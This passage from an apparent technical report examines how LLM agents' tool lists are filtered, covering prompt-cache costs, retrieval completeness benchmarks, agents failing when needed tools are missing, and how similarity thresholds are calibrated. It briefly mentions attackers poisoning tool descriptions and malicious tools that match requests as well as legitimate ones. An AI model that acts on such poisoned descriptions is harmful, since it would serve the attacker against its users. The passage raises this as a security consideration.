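The changing shortlist has 95% fewer tool tokens than the full list but costs more than four times as much per turn. A shortlist fixed for the session is the cheapest of the three options, but the agent may lack a tool it needs later.

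A changing shortlist can still be cheaper in a short conversation. Let T be the tokens in the full list, S those in the shortlist, H those in the conversation, and r the price of a cached token as a share of the ordinary price. The changing shortlist costs S + H and the stable full list costs r(T + H), so the shortlist is cheaper when:

H < (rT − S) / (1 − r)

With the figures above, this is a conversation shorter than about 2,200 tokens. The limit would be about 22,800 tokens if the full list had 225,000, roughly what 1,500 tools added in GatewayBench.

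Cached tokens now often cost less than a tenth of the ordinary price, which makes a changing list relatively more expensive. Anthropic charges 0.1 times the ordinary price for them on most of its models, 0.05 times on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.025 times (the one-fortieth in the table) on Claude Fable 5.2. On Fable 5.2, the stable list costs 1.4 cents per turn and the changing shortlist costs 25.6 cents. OpenAI charges 0.1 times on most recent models and 0.05 times on several, including GPT-6.2 Astra. At 0.05, the formula gives a limit of zero for the 100-tool example, so the changing shortlist is never cheaper once the full list is in the cache.

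The full list must first be stored in the cache, however. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the ordinary price to store text for five minutes and twice the ordinary price for an hour. OpenAI charges 1.25 times for at least 30 minutes and 2.5 times for at least 12 hours on GPT-5.6 and later models. At the lower rate, storing the 40,000-token list costs 50,000 units, against 2,500 for the shortlist. An agent that answers one question and stops gains nothing from storing the list. A user who returns after a long break may have to pay to store it again, although Anthropic restarts the five minutes each time a request uses the cache.

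Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, compared an agent's costs with and without caching. Four models answered research questions through repeated web searches, with 10,000 tokens of standing instructions. The best caching method for each model cut costs by between 41% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 80% (GPT-5.2). To turn caching off, the researchers put a different random identifier at the start of each prompt. A filter that changes the tool list every turn would have much the same effect, so the agent could lose most of that saving. The researchers did not test changing tool lists, but they advise against them.

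*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to building the software around a model, recommends sorting tools by name because changing their order breaks the cache. A filter that lists tools by similarity could lose the cache when two tools swap places, even if it selects the same tools.

Organisations that run their own models may not pay per token, but cached tool descriptions still take up memory. *TRACE* (2026) proposes removing unneeded tools from the cache. In its example, an agent with 32 tools has to move a file into a new directory. The reference solution uses three of the tools, and the other 29 descriptions would normally stay in memory for the whole task.

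### Adding tools without losing the cache

Tool search avoids most of this problem by leaving the start of the prompt unchanged. When the model finds a deferred tool, the tool's definition goes into the conversation at that point, as Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* explains, and everything before it stays in the cache. OpenAI's version has the same effect.

A filter that runs before the model can now also add tools during a conversation. On supported Claude models, a test feature lets the developer's software put a new tool's definition in a new message and leave the original list unchanged. OpenAI has an equivalent. A filter could choose a few tools at the start, score later requests as they arrive and add whatever is missing. But the definitions accumulate, so ten additions of five new tools, at 400 tokens per tool, put another 20,000 tokens into the context. Removing a tool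 breaks the cache from that point on.

In Tool Attention, Sadani and Kumar put the tool summaries, which rarely change, at the start of the prompt and the full definitions just before the user's message. They report a cache hit rate of 84% over a 30-turn session, compared with 22% for a design that loads every definition and loses the cache whenever the tool list changes. They projected their cost and speed figures from token counts and published prices.

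OpenAI also lets developers restrict which tools the model may call without changing the list of tools it receives. This preserves the cache and may prevent some wrong calls, but it saves no tokens because the model still receives every description, including any that an attacker has poisoned.

### What happens to the bill

Billed costs confirm that a large cut in tokens can lead to a small cut in spending. Partee and colleagues, who work for Arcade and tested its product, compared giving agents a fixed list of 100 tools with letting them search the same 100. Two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, carried out office workflows in applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce.

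With Codex, searching for tools reduced input tokens by 17% but the bill by only 5.5%, and the uncertainty range for the change in the bill included zero. The cache supplied 85% of the input when the agent searched and 87% with the fixed list, so most of the tokens that searching removed were already cheap. With Claude Code, input fell by 40% and the bill by 21.8%. Part of that reduction came from keeping large tool results out of the conversation, which the search system also did in the Claude Code tests. The bill fell by 40.0% on workflows chosen for their large results and by 7.9% on the standard ones. Neither agent's completion rate changed significantly.

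Input savings depended heavily on the number of searches. Codex workflows with one search used a median of 28% less input than with the fixed list, while those with three searches used 32% more. Searching increased input by 22% on short lookups with catalogues of 8 to 37 tools. Partee and colleagues estimate, from a cost model based on use of their product, that a fixed list is cheaper below about 25 to 28 tools. Anthropic suggests considering tool search from 10 tools upwards, but partly for accuracy.

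Other ways of shortening the context have had similar results. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, tested software that compresses tool results in Claude Code. The most aggressive version removed 38.4% of the tokens in those results, but the bill rose by 6.8%. Storing and reading cached text made up about 80% of the bill, and the agent sometimes took extra steps to recover information that compression had removed. *Think or Remember* (2026) cites a study by Hoy and colleagues in which rewriting the context before each call reduced input tokens but raised the estimated cost for two models.

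Tool results made up about 3% of the cost in Weinberger and Hozez's analysis, so compressing them could save little. The system prompt and tool definitions together made up 75%. The analysis does not separate the two, so the share that a tool filter could remove is unknown, but it may be considerably larger than the saving from compression.

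## How a needed tool gets left out

A shortlist saves money only if the agent can still finish its task. Partee and colleagues give the example of an agent that must find and then edit an issue in Linear, a program for tracking software projects. If the filter includes the editing tool but leaves out the one that finds issues, the task fails. Published scores may count this shortlist as a success, half a success or a failure, depending on the measure.

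### Three measures of the same shortlist

Let R be the set of tools a request needs and L the shortlist. Three common measures score each request as follows, and the published figure for each measure is its average over all requests.

| Measure | Score for one request | Linear example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 1 if L contains at least one tool from R, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Recall | the share of the tools in R that are also in L | 0.5 |
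| Completeness | 1 if L contains every tool in R, otherwise 0 | 0 |

*Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* emphasises its hit rate of 97.1% with three tools per request, but recall for the same shortlists was 59.6%.

| Tools on the shortlist | Hit rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 95.7% | 48.3% |
| 3 | 97.1% | 59.6% |
| 5 | 97.1% | 72.5% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 90.6% |

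Requests in this test had about three relevant tools on average. The ten-tool lists included 90.6% of all the relevant tools, an average of 2.65 per list, so 26.5% of the tools listed were relevant. A three-tool list therefore nearly always contained a relevant tool but often left out another.

These figures have two weaknesses. With one tool on the list, the hit rate and the share of listed tools that are relevant should be equal, but the paper reports 85.0% and 92.1%. The paper also does not report completeness, and low recall does not always mean a failed task, since an agent needs only one of two tools that can both read a file.

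Even random selection can produce a high hit rate. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) considers an agent with 58 tools, of which about four are relevant to a task. A random selection of 40 tools would include at least one relevant tool 99.3% of the time.

Completeness, meaning that every needed tool makes the list, matters most for an agent that cannot look for more tools. It is much harder to achieve than high recall. Suppose a request needs six tools and each independently has a 90% chance of making the list. Expected recall is 90%, but the chance that all six make the list is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. For all six to make the list 90% of the time, each would need a chance of about 98%.

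### Why a needed tool scores too low

A needed tool can be left off the list even without an attacker crowding it out. Sometimes the request names a product that no tool description mentions. Keyword search could not match the request for Slack at PayPal for this reason, but embeddings could. Embeddings help less when the request states a goal and the tool performs a technical step towards it. *TheMCPCompany* gives the example of backing up a storage account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The agent may need a tool that assigns roles, which determine who can do what, and that tool's description has little in common with a request about backups.

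Other tools are left out because they only supply information for a later step. In the refund example, get_order was missed because the user had no reason to mention looking up the order. Partee and colleagues found that 504 (43%) of the 1,181 tools in a set Arcade built and optimised itself need an identifier that only an earlier call can produce.

Follow-up messages often contain almost nothing to match. The embedding of "do it again", for example, contains nothing about refunds or email. In *How to handle confirmations and follow-up inputs in Spring AI tool-calling*, a GitHub discussion, a developer describes an application that asks users to confirm certain actions. When they reply "yes" or "go ahead", the semantic search fails to select the right tool. The model still has the earlier conversation, but the filter searches with only the new message. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*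 (2026) includes follow-ups that leave out details, refer to something by a pronoun, or depend on a message several turns back.

One solution is to have a language model rewrite the message so that it makes sense alone, for example as "refund another order and tell the customer". Tests on document search suggest that this works. *MTRAG* (2025) concludes that rewriting is necessary and effective for such questions. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) got better results from joining the rewritten question to the user's original message than from using either alone. *PCTD* (2026) applies a similar idea to tools: a model reads the conversation so far and writes out the separate subtasks before the search. Each of these methods adds a model call before the filter can run.

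A needed tool can also be left out because near-identical tools rank above it. When Saha and colleagues searched PayPal's catalogue for a way to schedule a meeting and send invitations, all five results were calendar tools from the same server. The tool for responding to a meeting came first because its description mentions scheduling and sending a response. The tool for creating an event came second, so a one-tool shortlist would have missed it. *Semantic Tool Discovery* reports its lowest recall for file tools, whose descriptions overlap heavily. A three-tool shortlist included 49.3% of the relevant file tools, compared with 86.7% for the time and weather tools.

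Finally, the need for a tool may appear only after an earlier call. Suppose get_order shows that the customer paid partly with a gift card. The agent now needs a tool that restores the card's balance, but the filter made its shortlist from a request that didn't mention a gift card, so scoring that request better would not help.

### Completeness on ToolRet

*Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (Zhang, October 2026) measured how completeness changes with the number of tools a request needs. The first test used ToolRet, a public benchmark with 7,961 requests and 44,453 tools from 35 collections. Each search covered only the request's own collection and shortlisted up to ten tools.

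| Search method | 1 tool needed | 2 tools | 3 tools | 4 or more | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings (bge-base) | 67.2% | 42.6% | 16.9% | 12.9% | 50.7% |
| Embeddings (e5-base) | 63.5% | 40.5% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 48.1% |
| COLT, first stage only | 64.2% | 52.5% | 23.4% | 12.9% | 52.3% |
| Split request, then embeddings | 66.4% | 45.0% | 23.3% | 16.9% | 52.0% |
| Graph-of-Skills, without a language model | 58.3% | 25.5% | 9.2% | 7.9% | 40.2% |

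COLT is a search system trained on examples of requests and the tools they need. Graph-of-Skills follows links between tools, such as when one tool's output is another's input.

The overall scores hide most of the decline because 55% of the requests need only one tool. They can also lead a developer to choose the wrong method. The bge-base model did best on requests that need one tool, but COLT completed about 10 percentage points more of the requests that need two.

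Misses tend to occur together in the same requests, whereas the six-tool calculation treated them as independent. For requests that needed four or more tools, bge-base had a recall of 45.9%. If each tool independently had that chance of being retrieved, a set of four would be complete only 4% of the time. In fact, 12.9% of these requests got every tool they needed, because some requests are easy to match throughout while others lose several tools at once.

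### Correct tools that the benchmark marks wrong

Some of the failures ToolRet records are caused by errors in its labels. A large catalogue often contains several tools that do the same job, but the benchmark accepts only one set of tools for each request. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for historical events on a particular date, for which the benchmark accepts one tool and counts four equivalents as wrong.

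Zhu and colleagues used language models to find equivalent tools for 7,360 of the requests. One model split each request into steps, another checked the 20 closest tools for each step, and a third checked whether the resulting combinations could complete the request. Each request had an average of 5.3 acceptable sets of tools. Among requests with at least one equivalent tool, 14.5% had the labelled tool outside the top ten and an equivalent inside it.

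With the new labels, eight general-purpose search methods scored an average of 6.5 points higher on NDCG@10, which gives more credit to correct tools near the top of the list. Completeness rose by about 5 points on average. The best of the eight still averaged only 52% completeness across ToolRet's three categories, so relabeling removed only a small part of the failures.

The correction can raise a score but never lower it, because it takes the best score across all acceptable sets of tools. The models also judged which sets were equivalent without running the tools. A separate test suggests that many of the substitutes work. On 568 tasks, agents with the substitutes had pass rates 3.5 to 6.5 percentage points higher than agents with the original tools, depending on the category. Zhu and colleagues do not break the correction down by the number of tools needed, so its effect on requests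 that need four or more is unknown.

### Six ways of searching for a complete set

Zhang then compared six search structures on two harder sets of tasks, AppWorld and MCP-Bench. AppWorld simulates everyday apps. The test had 345 requests and 456 tools, and a typical request needed six tools. MCP-Bench has tasks for real MCP servers, and Zhang used 103 of those tasks with 257 tools. In both tests, the shortlist held up to 16 tools.

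The simplest structure compares the whole request with each tool, using either keywords or embeddings. The second uses a model to split the request into parts, then searches for tools that match each one. In the hierarchical structure, represented by AnyTool, language models explore the catalogue app by app. MCP-Zero chooses servers before tools, and Graph-of-Skills follows links between tools. The sixth learns which tools belong together. Zhang tested two examples of it, COLT and a simplified version of HYSET.

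| Search method | AppWorld, complete | MCP-Bench, complete | Model calls per request | Time for those calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords (BM25) | 0% | 12.6% | 0 | none |
| Embeddings (e5-base) | 6.4% | 33.0% | 0 | none |
| Split request, then embeddings | 3.5% | 35.9% | 1 | 6–16 s |
| AnyTool | 30.1% | 39.8% | 31–38 | about 5 min |
| MCP-Zero | 0% | 24.3% | 1 | 4–12 s |
| Graph-of-Skills | 9.6% | 24.3% | 0 | none |
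| COLT, trained on each test's tools | 32.8% | 58.3% | 0 | none |
| HYSET, simplified and trained | 0% | 3.9% | 0 | none |

On AppWorld, no method completed more than 10% of requests unless it had trained on AppWorld's catalogue or made more than one model call per request. Substitute tools can explain little of this, because only 48 of the 3,801 inputs in Zhang's data can come from more than one tool.

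Some of the low scores understate what the methods can do. The embedding models were small, and larger ones do better on ToolRet. MCP-Zero normally requests tools one at a time as the task proceeds, but here it had to request them all at the start. The simplified HYSET was trained without the part that rewards sets of tools for completing tasks.

bge-base returned an incomplete set of tools for 338 AppWorld requests. In 284 of these cases, it left out a tool for a final action, such as sending a message, and it may have left out prerequisites in many of them as well. AnyTool, by contrast, usually found the tool that the request asked for, but in 162 of its 241 incomplete results, the main problem was a missing tool that supplied one of the inputs.

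AppWorld's full catalogue takes about 65,000 tokens, which fits in the model's context. A developer with a catalogue of this size could avoid leaving out a needed tool by listing every tool, and an unchanged list can stay in the cache.

### What happens when a tool is missing

Zhang ran an agent on 60 AppWorld tasks with COLT's shortlist of 16 tools and no way to search for others. The agent succeeded on all 21 tasks for which the shortlist included every required tool, but on only 2 of the other 39. Those 39 tasks might also have been harder, so Zhang repeated all 60 with exactly the required tools. The agent then succeeded on 26 of the 39, which suggests that missing tools caused most of the failures.

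Across all 60 tasks, the agent used about twice as many prompt tokens with COLT's shortlists as with the correct tools (15.1 million against 7.4 million). It also took a median of 32 steps instead of 19. A missing tool can therefore undo some of the saving the filter was meant to provide.

An agent may also carry on with the wrong tool. *Plan or Retrieve First?* (Zhang, Surana and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, looked at cases in which the search had missed every correct tool. The model refused in only 26% to 47% of them, depending on the search method and the type of request. In *TheMCPCompany*, GPT-4.1 sometimes needed to send a direct message but found a tool for posting in a channel, so it posted there and tagged the person.

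### Splitting the request or planning first

A model can split a request into parts so that each part gets its own search. On AppWorld, this raised recall from 19.0% with bge-base alone to 41.7%, but completeness rose only from 2.0% to 3.5%. On MCP-Bench, completeness rose from 27.2% to 35.9%. The model call took a median of 6 seconds on AppWorld and 16 seconds on MCP-Bench. On ToolRet, the model split 76% of the requests that needed only one tool, but this did no clear harm, as completeness stayed about the same.

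Better splits could help much more, at least for code tools. Zhu and colleagues tested splits written by a model that had seen the documentation of the correct tools, which no real system could do. With one small embedding model, completeness rose from 63.6% to 88.1% for code tools but only from 33.8% to 39.6% for web tools. Even splits this good would therefore leave many web requests incomplete.

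Arcade's agents split their own requests, and their first search returned every required tool in 304 of 327 sessions. In the other 23 sessions, the first search missed the tools for 24 required calls. Partee and colleagues blame the ranking for only one of these. For ten others, the agent found the tool later by searching for a task it had left out of its first search. No search returned the tools for the remaining 13.

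The Apple researchers tested a related method, in which a model first describes hypothetical tools for the task and the software then searches for the closest real ones. They used a catalogue of 46,984 API operations and gave the model five results. A "tool" in this catalogue is a service that may offer several operations, so even a request that involves one tool can need several operations.

| Type of request | Recall, searching directly | Recall, planning first | Extra tokens |
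|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 37.2% | 28.9% | 75% |
| Several tools in one category | 14.3% | 18.8% | 80% |
| Several tools across categories | 16.0% | 17.2% | 104% |

Planning worsened results on simple requests because the model dropped useful names. When one user asked for the latest news about crime in Germany, a direct search found a service called German Police and Crime News Live. With planning, the model invented a general news search tool, and the search missed the German service. Planning did better on a request about a trip to London that needed tools for hotels, internet addresses and currency. It found half of the required operations, while the direct search found none.

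The gain from planning before searching was statistically significant for several tools in one category, but the smaller gain across categories was not. In the first case, direct search achieved nearly the same gain when it returned ten results instead of five. It reached a recall of 18.6% without an extra model call, although the model had to read five more descriptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest searching directly when the best match scores highly and planning first otherwise, but they have not tested such a rule.

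### Learning which tools belong together

COLT had the highest completeness in both of Zhang's tests and made no model calls during the search, but it first has to be trained on example requests that someone has labelled with the tools they need from the same catalogue. For AppWorld, it used 90 labelled requests for training and another 57 for choosing the best version of the trained model. A company whose tools change often may have to repeat some of this work.

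COLT completed 58.9% of requests in AppWorld's normal test but only 17.1% in its challenge test. Of the needed tools that COLT left out, 58% on AppWorld and 90% on MCP-Bench ranked between 17th and 50th, so a longer shortlist, or a second model that reorders the top 50, could recover many of them.

*Tools Are Not Islands* (2026) introduced HYSET, which can include a tool that scores poorly alone. It first selects the tools that best match the request, then adds candidates that it learned in training complement them, and finally scores whole sets. In the refund example, get_order could be included because it complements refund_payment, even if its own description matches the request poorly.

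### Better scoring and fuller descriptions

Hybrid scoring takes much less computation than splitting or planning because it needs no language model call. Arcade adds a reranker, a model that reads the request with each leading candidate and then reorders them. On ToolRet, this system put every required tool in the top ten for 45.2% of requests, compared with 28.8% for BM25. Partee and colleagues also trained the models on examples of tasks and tools, so hybrid scoring accounts for only part of the gain.

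PayPal's hybrid system found at least one suitable tool among its top five results for 43 of 45 requests, but this hit rate doesn't measure whether it found every tool a request needed. Saha and colleagues do not compare the system with keywords or embeddings alone on the same requests.

A reranker cannot recover a tool that the initial search missed. *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (Sorathiya, Zhang and Akhbari, 2026) found that about 70% of the errors in its largest catalogues occurred because the initial search left the correct tool out of its top 15. One remedy is to have a language model write a fuller description, including keywords and example uses, when a tool is added to the catalogue. In a test with 1,000 tools that had only names, this raised recall in the top 15 from 13.4% to 46.7%.

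Fuller tool descriptions help mainly when the originals are poor. Sorathiya and colleagues found that they barely changed how often the correct tool ranked first on the full ToolRet benchmark. In a separate collection of MCP skills, that rate fell by 4.4 percentage points because the added keywords weakened matches that were already good.

### Tools that are always on the list

Some tools are useful for so many tasks that a developer can exempt them from the filter. AppWorld does this with six tools that provide the user's account details and passwords, since agents need these to log in to other apps. At 400 tokens each, six tools would add 2,400 tokens to every call, but the provider can cache them because they never change.

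Zhang's agent had these six tools in every run, so the experiment does not show how much they helped. A fixed list also works only for common needs. It would work poorly for Arcade's 504 tools that need an identifier from an earlier call if many of those identifiers come from different tools.

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, uses semantic similarity filtering to keep less common tools from being left out. Copilot arranges tools in groups that the model can open when needed. Before the model opens any group, Copilot compares the request with every tool and adds the most likely matches directly. The tool for merging code changes can then be available from the start, even though it belongs to a larger group.

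### Searching again during the task

A filter can run again after each tool call. *Dynamic Tool Dependency Retrieval for Lightweight Function Calling* (2025) describes a method that selects tools using both the request and the calls already made. On one test set, the model chose the correct next tool 65.1% of the time with a trained version of this method and 23.1% with BM25. Some of that gain probably comes from the training. Replacing the tool list after every call breaks the prompt cache.

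The agent can instead run its own searches. In *TheMCPCompany*, a search based only on the task's wording had a recall of 16.2% with 20 results. When models wrote their own queries as they worked, GPT-4.1 reached 44.9% while retrieving an average of 13.5 tools, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 69.7%. In one task, the agent found a tool for sending a message, saw that it required a username, and searched for a way to look it up. Stronger models often noticed such needs from a tool's inputs, while GPT-4.1 often searched again only after a call had failed.

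When GPT-5 searched for tools itself, it scored 52.3 out of 100 on the benchmark's office tasks, close to the 54.5 it scored when given the correct tools. The smaller GPT-5-mini scored 32.1 when it searched and 49.3 when given the correct tools. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may search better. The cost depends on how often a model searches, as Arcade's tests showed.

*TheMCPCompany* examined tasks that GPT-4.1 completed when given the correct tools but failed when it had to search for them. In half of these tasks, GPT-4.1 found the right tools but did not follow the instructions. For example, it deleted only some of the code repositories when told to delete them all.

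## Choosing the threshold and the number of tools

A longer shortlist leaves out fewer needed tools, but it gives the model more to read and more wrong tools to choose from. Developers control its length by setting the maximum number of tools (k) and the minimum similarity score (the threshold). Raising k from five to ten adds at most five tools, whereas the number added by lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.3 depends on the embedding model, the text describing each tool and the request.

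### Why a similarity score has no fixed meaning

*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compares six embedding models on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. All six ranked the pairs about equally well, but their similarity scores fell in very different ranges. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 84.5% with gte-base.

Even unrelated texts can score highly. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu, 2026) reports the average similarity of randomly paired user requests for two models. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports the same measure for two other models, using pairs of comments.

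| Embedding model | Average similarity of random pairs | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | about 0 | user requests |
| mpnet | 0.11 | comments |
| BGE | 0.52 | comments |
| gte-base | 0.69 to 0.76 | user requests |

A threshold of 0.3 would exclude most unrelated texts with MiniLM or mpnet but admit most of them with BGE or gte-base. Kulkarni and colleagues saw this in a semantic cache, which reuses a stored answer when a new request is close enough to an old one. When they applied MiniLM's threshold of 0.55 to gte-base, the cache treated every request as a match.

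The same could happen to a tool filter. LiteLLM pairs its default threshold of 0.3 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. In a test of five words, including "apple", "Facebook" and "Jamaica", *Embeddings similarity threshold* found an average similarity of about 0.43 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3 models and 0.85 with the older ada-002. Single words are a poor substitute for tool descriptions, but if a developer switched LiteLLM to ada-002 and kept the threshold at 0.3, the filter would probably exclude nothing.

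These differences come partly from training. A developer of the E5 embedding model attributes its scores of 0.7 to 1.0 to a low "temperature" in training (*cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a discussion on the model's page). The training software divides each score by the temperature before comparing matching and non-matching pairs. At E5's temperature of 0.01, a matching pair's lead of 0.05 becomes 5, which gives it about 148 times (e⁵) the weight of a non-matching pair. Training therefore does little to push unrelated texts further apart once the matching pair has this small lead.

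Text length also changes the scores. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length* compared the same comments cut to different lengths and found that their average BGE similarity rose from 0.452 to 0.612 as the texts got longer. But *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that when search models compare a request with a document, they score a single relevant sentence higher than the same sentence followed by the rest of its document. A tool with a long, careful description may therefore score lower than one with a single matching line.

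Similarity scores are not comparable between requests. In *Relevance Filtering for Embedding-based Retrieval*, Rossi, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied one threshold to 6,980 web search questions, each with 1,000 candidate passages. They set it to keep 95% of the relevant passages the search had found. For many questions it kept all 1,000 passages, and for 0.6% it kept none. They explain that training compares the candidates for one request with each other, so a score of 0.6 can be high for one request and low for another.

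### The cost of each mistake

A threshold that is too high loses needed tools, and one that is too low admits unneeded ones. To compare these errors, let P(θ) be the share of requests that lose a needed tool at threshold θ, and N(θ) the average number of unneeded tools admitted. If a loss costs A and each unneeded tool costs B, then:

expected cost per request = A × P(θ) + B × N(θ)

The table applies this to invented figures, with a loss costing 100.

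| Threshold | Requests that lose a needed tool | Unneeded tools admitted | Cost if an extra tool costs 0.5 | Cost if an extra tool costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 14 | 2 + 7 = 9 | 2 + 140 = 142 |
| 0.3 | 6% | 5 | 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 | 6 + 50 = 56 |
| 0.4 | 15% | 1.5 | 15 + 0.75 = 15.75 | 15 + 15 = 30 |

A threshold of 0.2 is cheapest if an extra tool costs less than about 0.44, 0.3 is cheapest if it costs between about 0.44 and 2.6, and 0.4 is cheapest if it costs more. An operator can therefore choose among these thresholds with only a rough estimate of what an extra tool costs.

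An extra tool does more harm if its description is long, if the model is easily confused, or if strangers wrote much of the catalogue. In the last case, a higher threshold reduces the number of strangers' descriptions the model reads, but it cannot separate malicious tools from legitimate ones, because both can match a request equally well. Losing a needed tool does less harm if the agent can search again. If the penalty is only 10 for losing a needed tool and 0.5 for each extra tool, a threshold of 0.4 gives the lowest total penalty, 2.25 per request.

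Developers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 score instead. F1 = 2H / (2H + M + E), where H is the number of needed tools found, M the number missed and E the number of extra tools. A missed tool and an extra tool therefore lower F1 equally, although in the first cost example a missed tool costs 200 times as much as an extra one. If each request in that example needs one tool, F1 is 0.27 at a threshold of 0.3 and 0.51 at 0.4. A developer using F1 would choose 0.4 and pay almost twice as much per request as at 0.3.

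### Calibrating on real requests

An operator can replace the invented figures with measured ones by labelling a sample of real requests with every tool each one needs and any acceptable substitutes. The operator then runs the filter on the sample at a range of thresholds, counts both kinds of error at each, and picks the threshold where the errors do the least harm overall. Testing that threshold on a second sample, not used to choose it, shows whether it performs as well on other requests.

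The sample should include requests that need no tool, in about the proportion that users send them. For these requests, the filter cannot remove a needed tool but can admit unneeded ones, so leaving such requests out makes low thresholds look better than they are. Public test sets are of little help. *MassTool* (2025) found that existing tool-search datasets contained only requests that need tools, and assembled 31,229 that do not.

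Sadani and Kumar recommend using 100 to 200 labelled requests to choose the threshold. They try values from 0.10 to 0.50 in steps of 0.02 and choose the one with the highest F1, which with MiniLM is usually between 0.22 and 0.32. A sample of this size gives only a rough estimate of how often the filter removes a needed tool. If this happens in 12 of 200 requests, the measured rate is 6%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 10%.

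A simulation that ran no live agents suggests that setting the threshold a little too low is safer than setting it a little too high. Lowering it from 0.28 to 0.15 added about 900 tool tokens per turn and reduced projected task success by 0.3 percentage points. Raising it to 0.40 saved about 900 tokens per turn but reduced projected success by 6 percentage points.

An operator who cannot put a price on each error can instead limit the share of requests that lose a needed tool. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) applies this kind of limit to multiple-choice answers using conformal prediction, which also suits tools. The operator takes n labelled requests that need tools, records the lowest score among each request's needed tools, and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. To limit losses to a share α, the operator sets the threshold to the score at position α × (n + 1), rounded down. With 199 requests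 and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score.

A new request of the same kind is equally likely to fall at any of the 200 positions, so its chance of falling below the threshold is 10 in 200, or 5%. With fewer than 19 requests, no threshold can guarantee a chance of at most 5%, and the method admits every tool. The guarantee holds on average over requests, so rare types of request may lose tools much more often. It also covers only the threshold, so a top-k limit can still cut a tool that passes.

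### When the model or the catalogue changes

A new embedding model needs a new threshold. Kulkarni and colleagues found a starting point without labels by matching positions in the two models' score distributions. Their MiniLM threshold, 0.55, was about the median similarity between a request and its nearest neighbour, so for gte-base they used that model's median, 0.85. This keeps the new threshold about as strict as the old one, but the old one may have been poor. On two of the three datasets, an AI judge found that the stored answer would have suited the new request in only 2% to 4% of the sampled matches that MiniLM's threshold accepted.

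Tacheny instead converted each model's scores to the scale of human ratings. When pairs were accepted at a threshold of 0.8 on the original scores, people had also rated 29% to 73% of them at least 0.8, depending on the model. After conversion, this share (the precision) rose to 79% to 86% across the six models. The converted scores no longer matched human ratings on two datasets that people had rated under different instructions, so an operator would need human ratings of requests and tools similar to its own.

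When tools are added to the catalogue, a threshold excludes no more needed tools than before, because a tool's similarity to the request does not depend on the other tools, but more unneeded ones may pass. With top-k, the list stays the same length, and new tools can push needed ones off it. In the Apple study by Zhang and colleagues, recall with five results fell from 64.6% to 37.5% on the simplest requests as the catalogue grew from 1,000 operations to 46,984. Rewriting a tool's description changes its scores, so an operator should rerun the labelled requests after any large update.

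### Rules that adapt to each request

A calibrated threshold still applies the same cutoff to every request. Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026) found in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* that the models with the best rankings were often among the worst when a fixed threshold was used to accept matches. Rescaling each score against the other candidates for the same request can help. Applying the same increasing formula to all scores does not, because a wrong match that outscores a correct match for another request will still outscore it.

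One way to do this is to standardise the scores:

z = (score − average score for the request) / standard deviation of those scores

In the refund example, the six scores have a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.19, so standardising turns refund_payment's 0.62 into 1.49 and get_order's 0.37 into 0.17. The standardised scores would be the same if another model gave six scores between 0.7 and 0.9 with the same relative spacing. But they don't show when every tool is a poor match. For "thanks, that's all", some tool will still score well above average.

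Dividing every score by the highest one has the same drawback, because the best match always gets 1. In Rossi and colleagues' test, this method removed 79% of passages, compared with 65% for a threshold on the original scores, while keeping the same share of relevant ones. Their own method removed 85%. It uses a small neural network to predict from each request's embedding how to convert the scores. It can return an empty list, but it needs a large set of labelled examples for training. The relevant passages it lost tended to belong to questions with rare words or spelling mistakes.

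Another approach is to cut the list at the largest gap between neighbouring scores. In the refund example, the largest gap is between get_order at 0.37 and sync_notes at 0.11, so the rule keeps exactly the four tools that might help. But if refund_payment scored 0.75 instead of 0.62, the largest gap would come right after it, and the rule would keep only that tool. Improving one tool's description could therefore remove the other three. The rule also keeps at least one tool for every request.

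A developer could also use the highest score, which the filter has already calculated, to decide when to search more widely. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar way to decide when to plan first, but they haven't tested it. When they searched with tool descriptions that a model had invented, the scores of correct and wrong matches barely differed on the simplest requests, averaging 0.874 and 0.872. The score may work better on users' own words, but a developer should check this before relying on it.

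### A test of adaptive list length

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, trained a small program to set the length of the list for each request. The program goes down the ranked tools one at a time and stops or continues after each, based on the scores so far. Its reward comes from a measure in *The 99% Success Paradox* that compares success with random selection. If one tool in a catalogue of N is correct, a list of K tools earns log₂(N / K) bits if it includes that tool and zero otherwise. A small penalty for each step also discourages long lists.

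The table compares these lists with fixed ones. Percentages show how often the list included the correct tool.

| Test | Adaptive list | Fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, 370 tools, BM25 | 7.4 tools on average, 90.3% | 50 tools, 90.8% |
| BFCL, 370 tools, embeddings | 1.4 tools, 85.0% | 5 tools, 97.5% |
| ToolBench, 50 candidates per request, embeddings | 4.4 tools, 61.9% | 5 tools, 64.7% |
| MetaTool, 100 candidates per request, BM25 | 80.7 tools, 96.2% | 50 tools, 83.7% |

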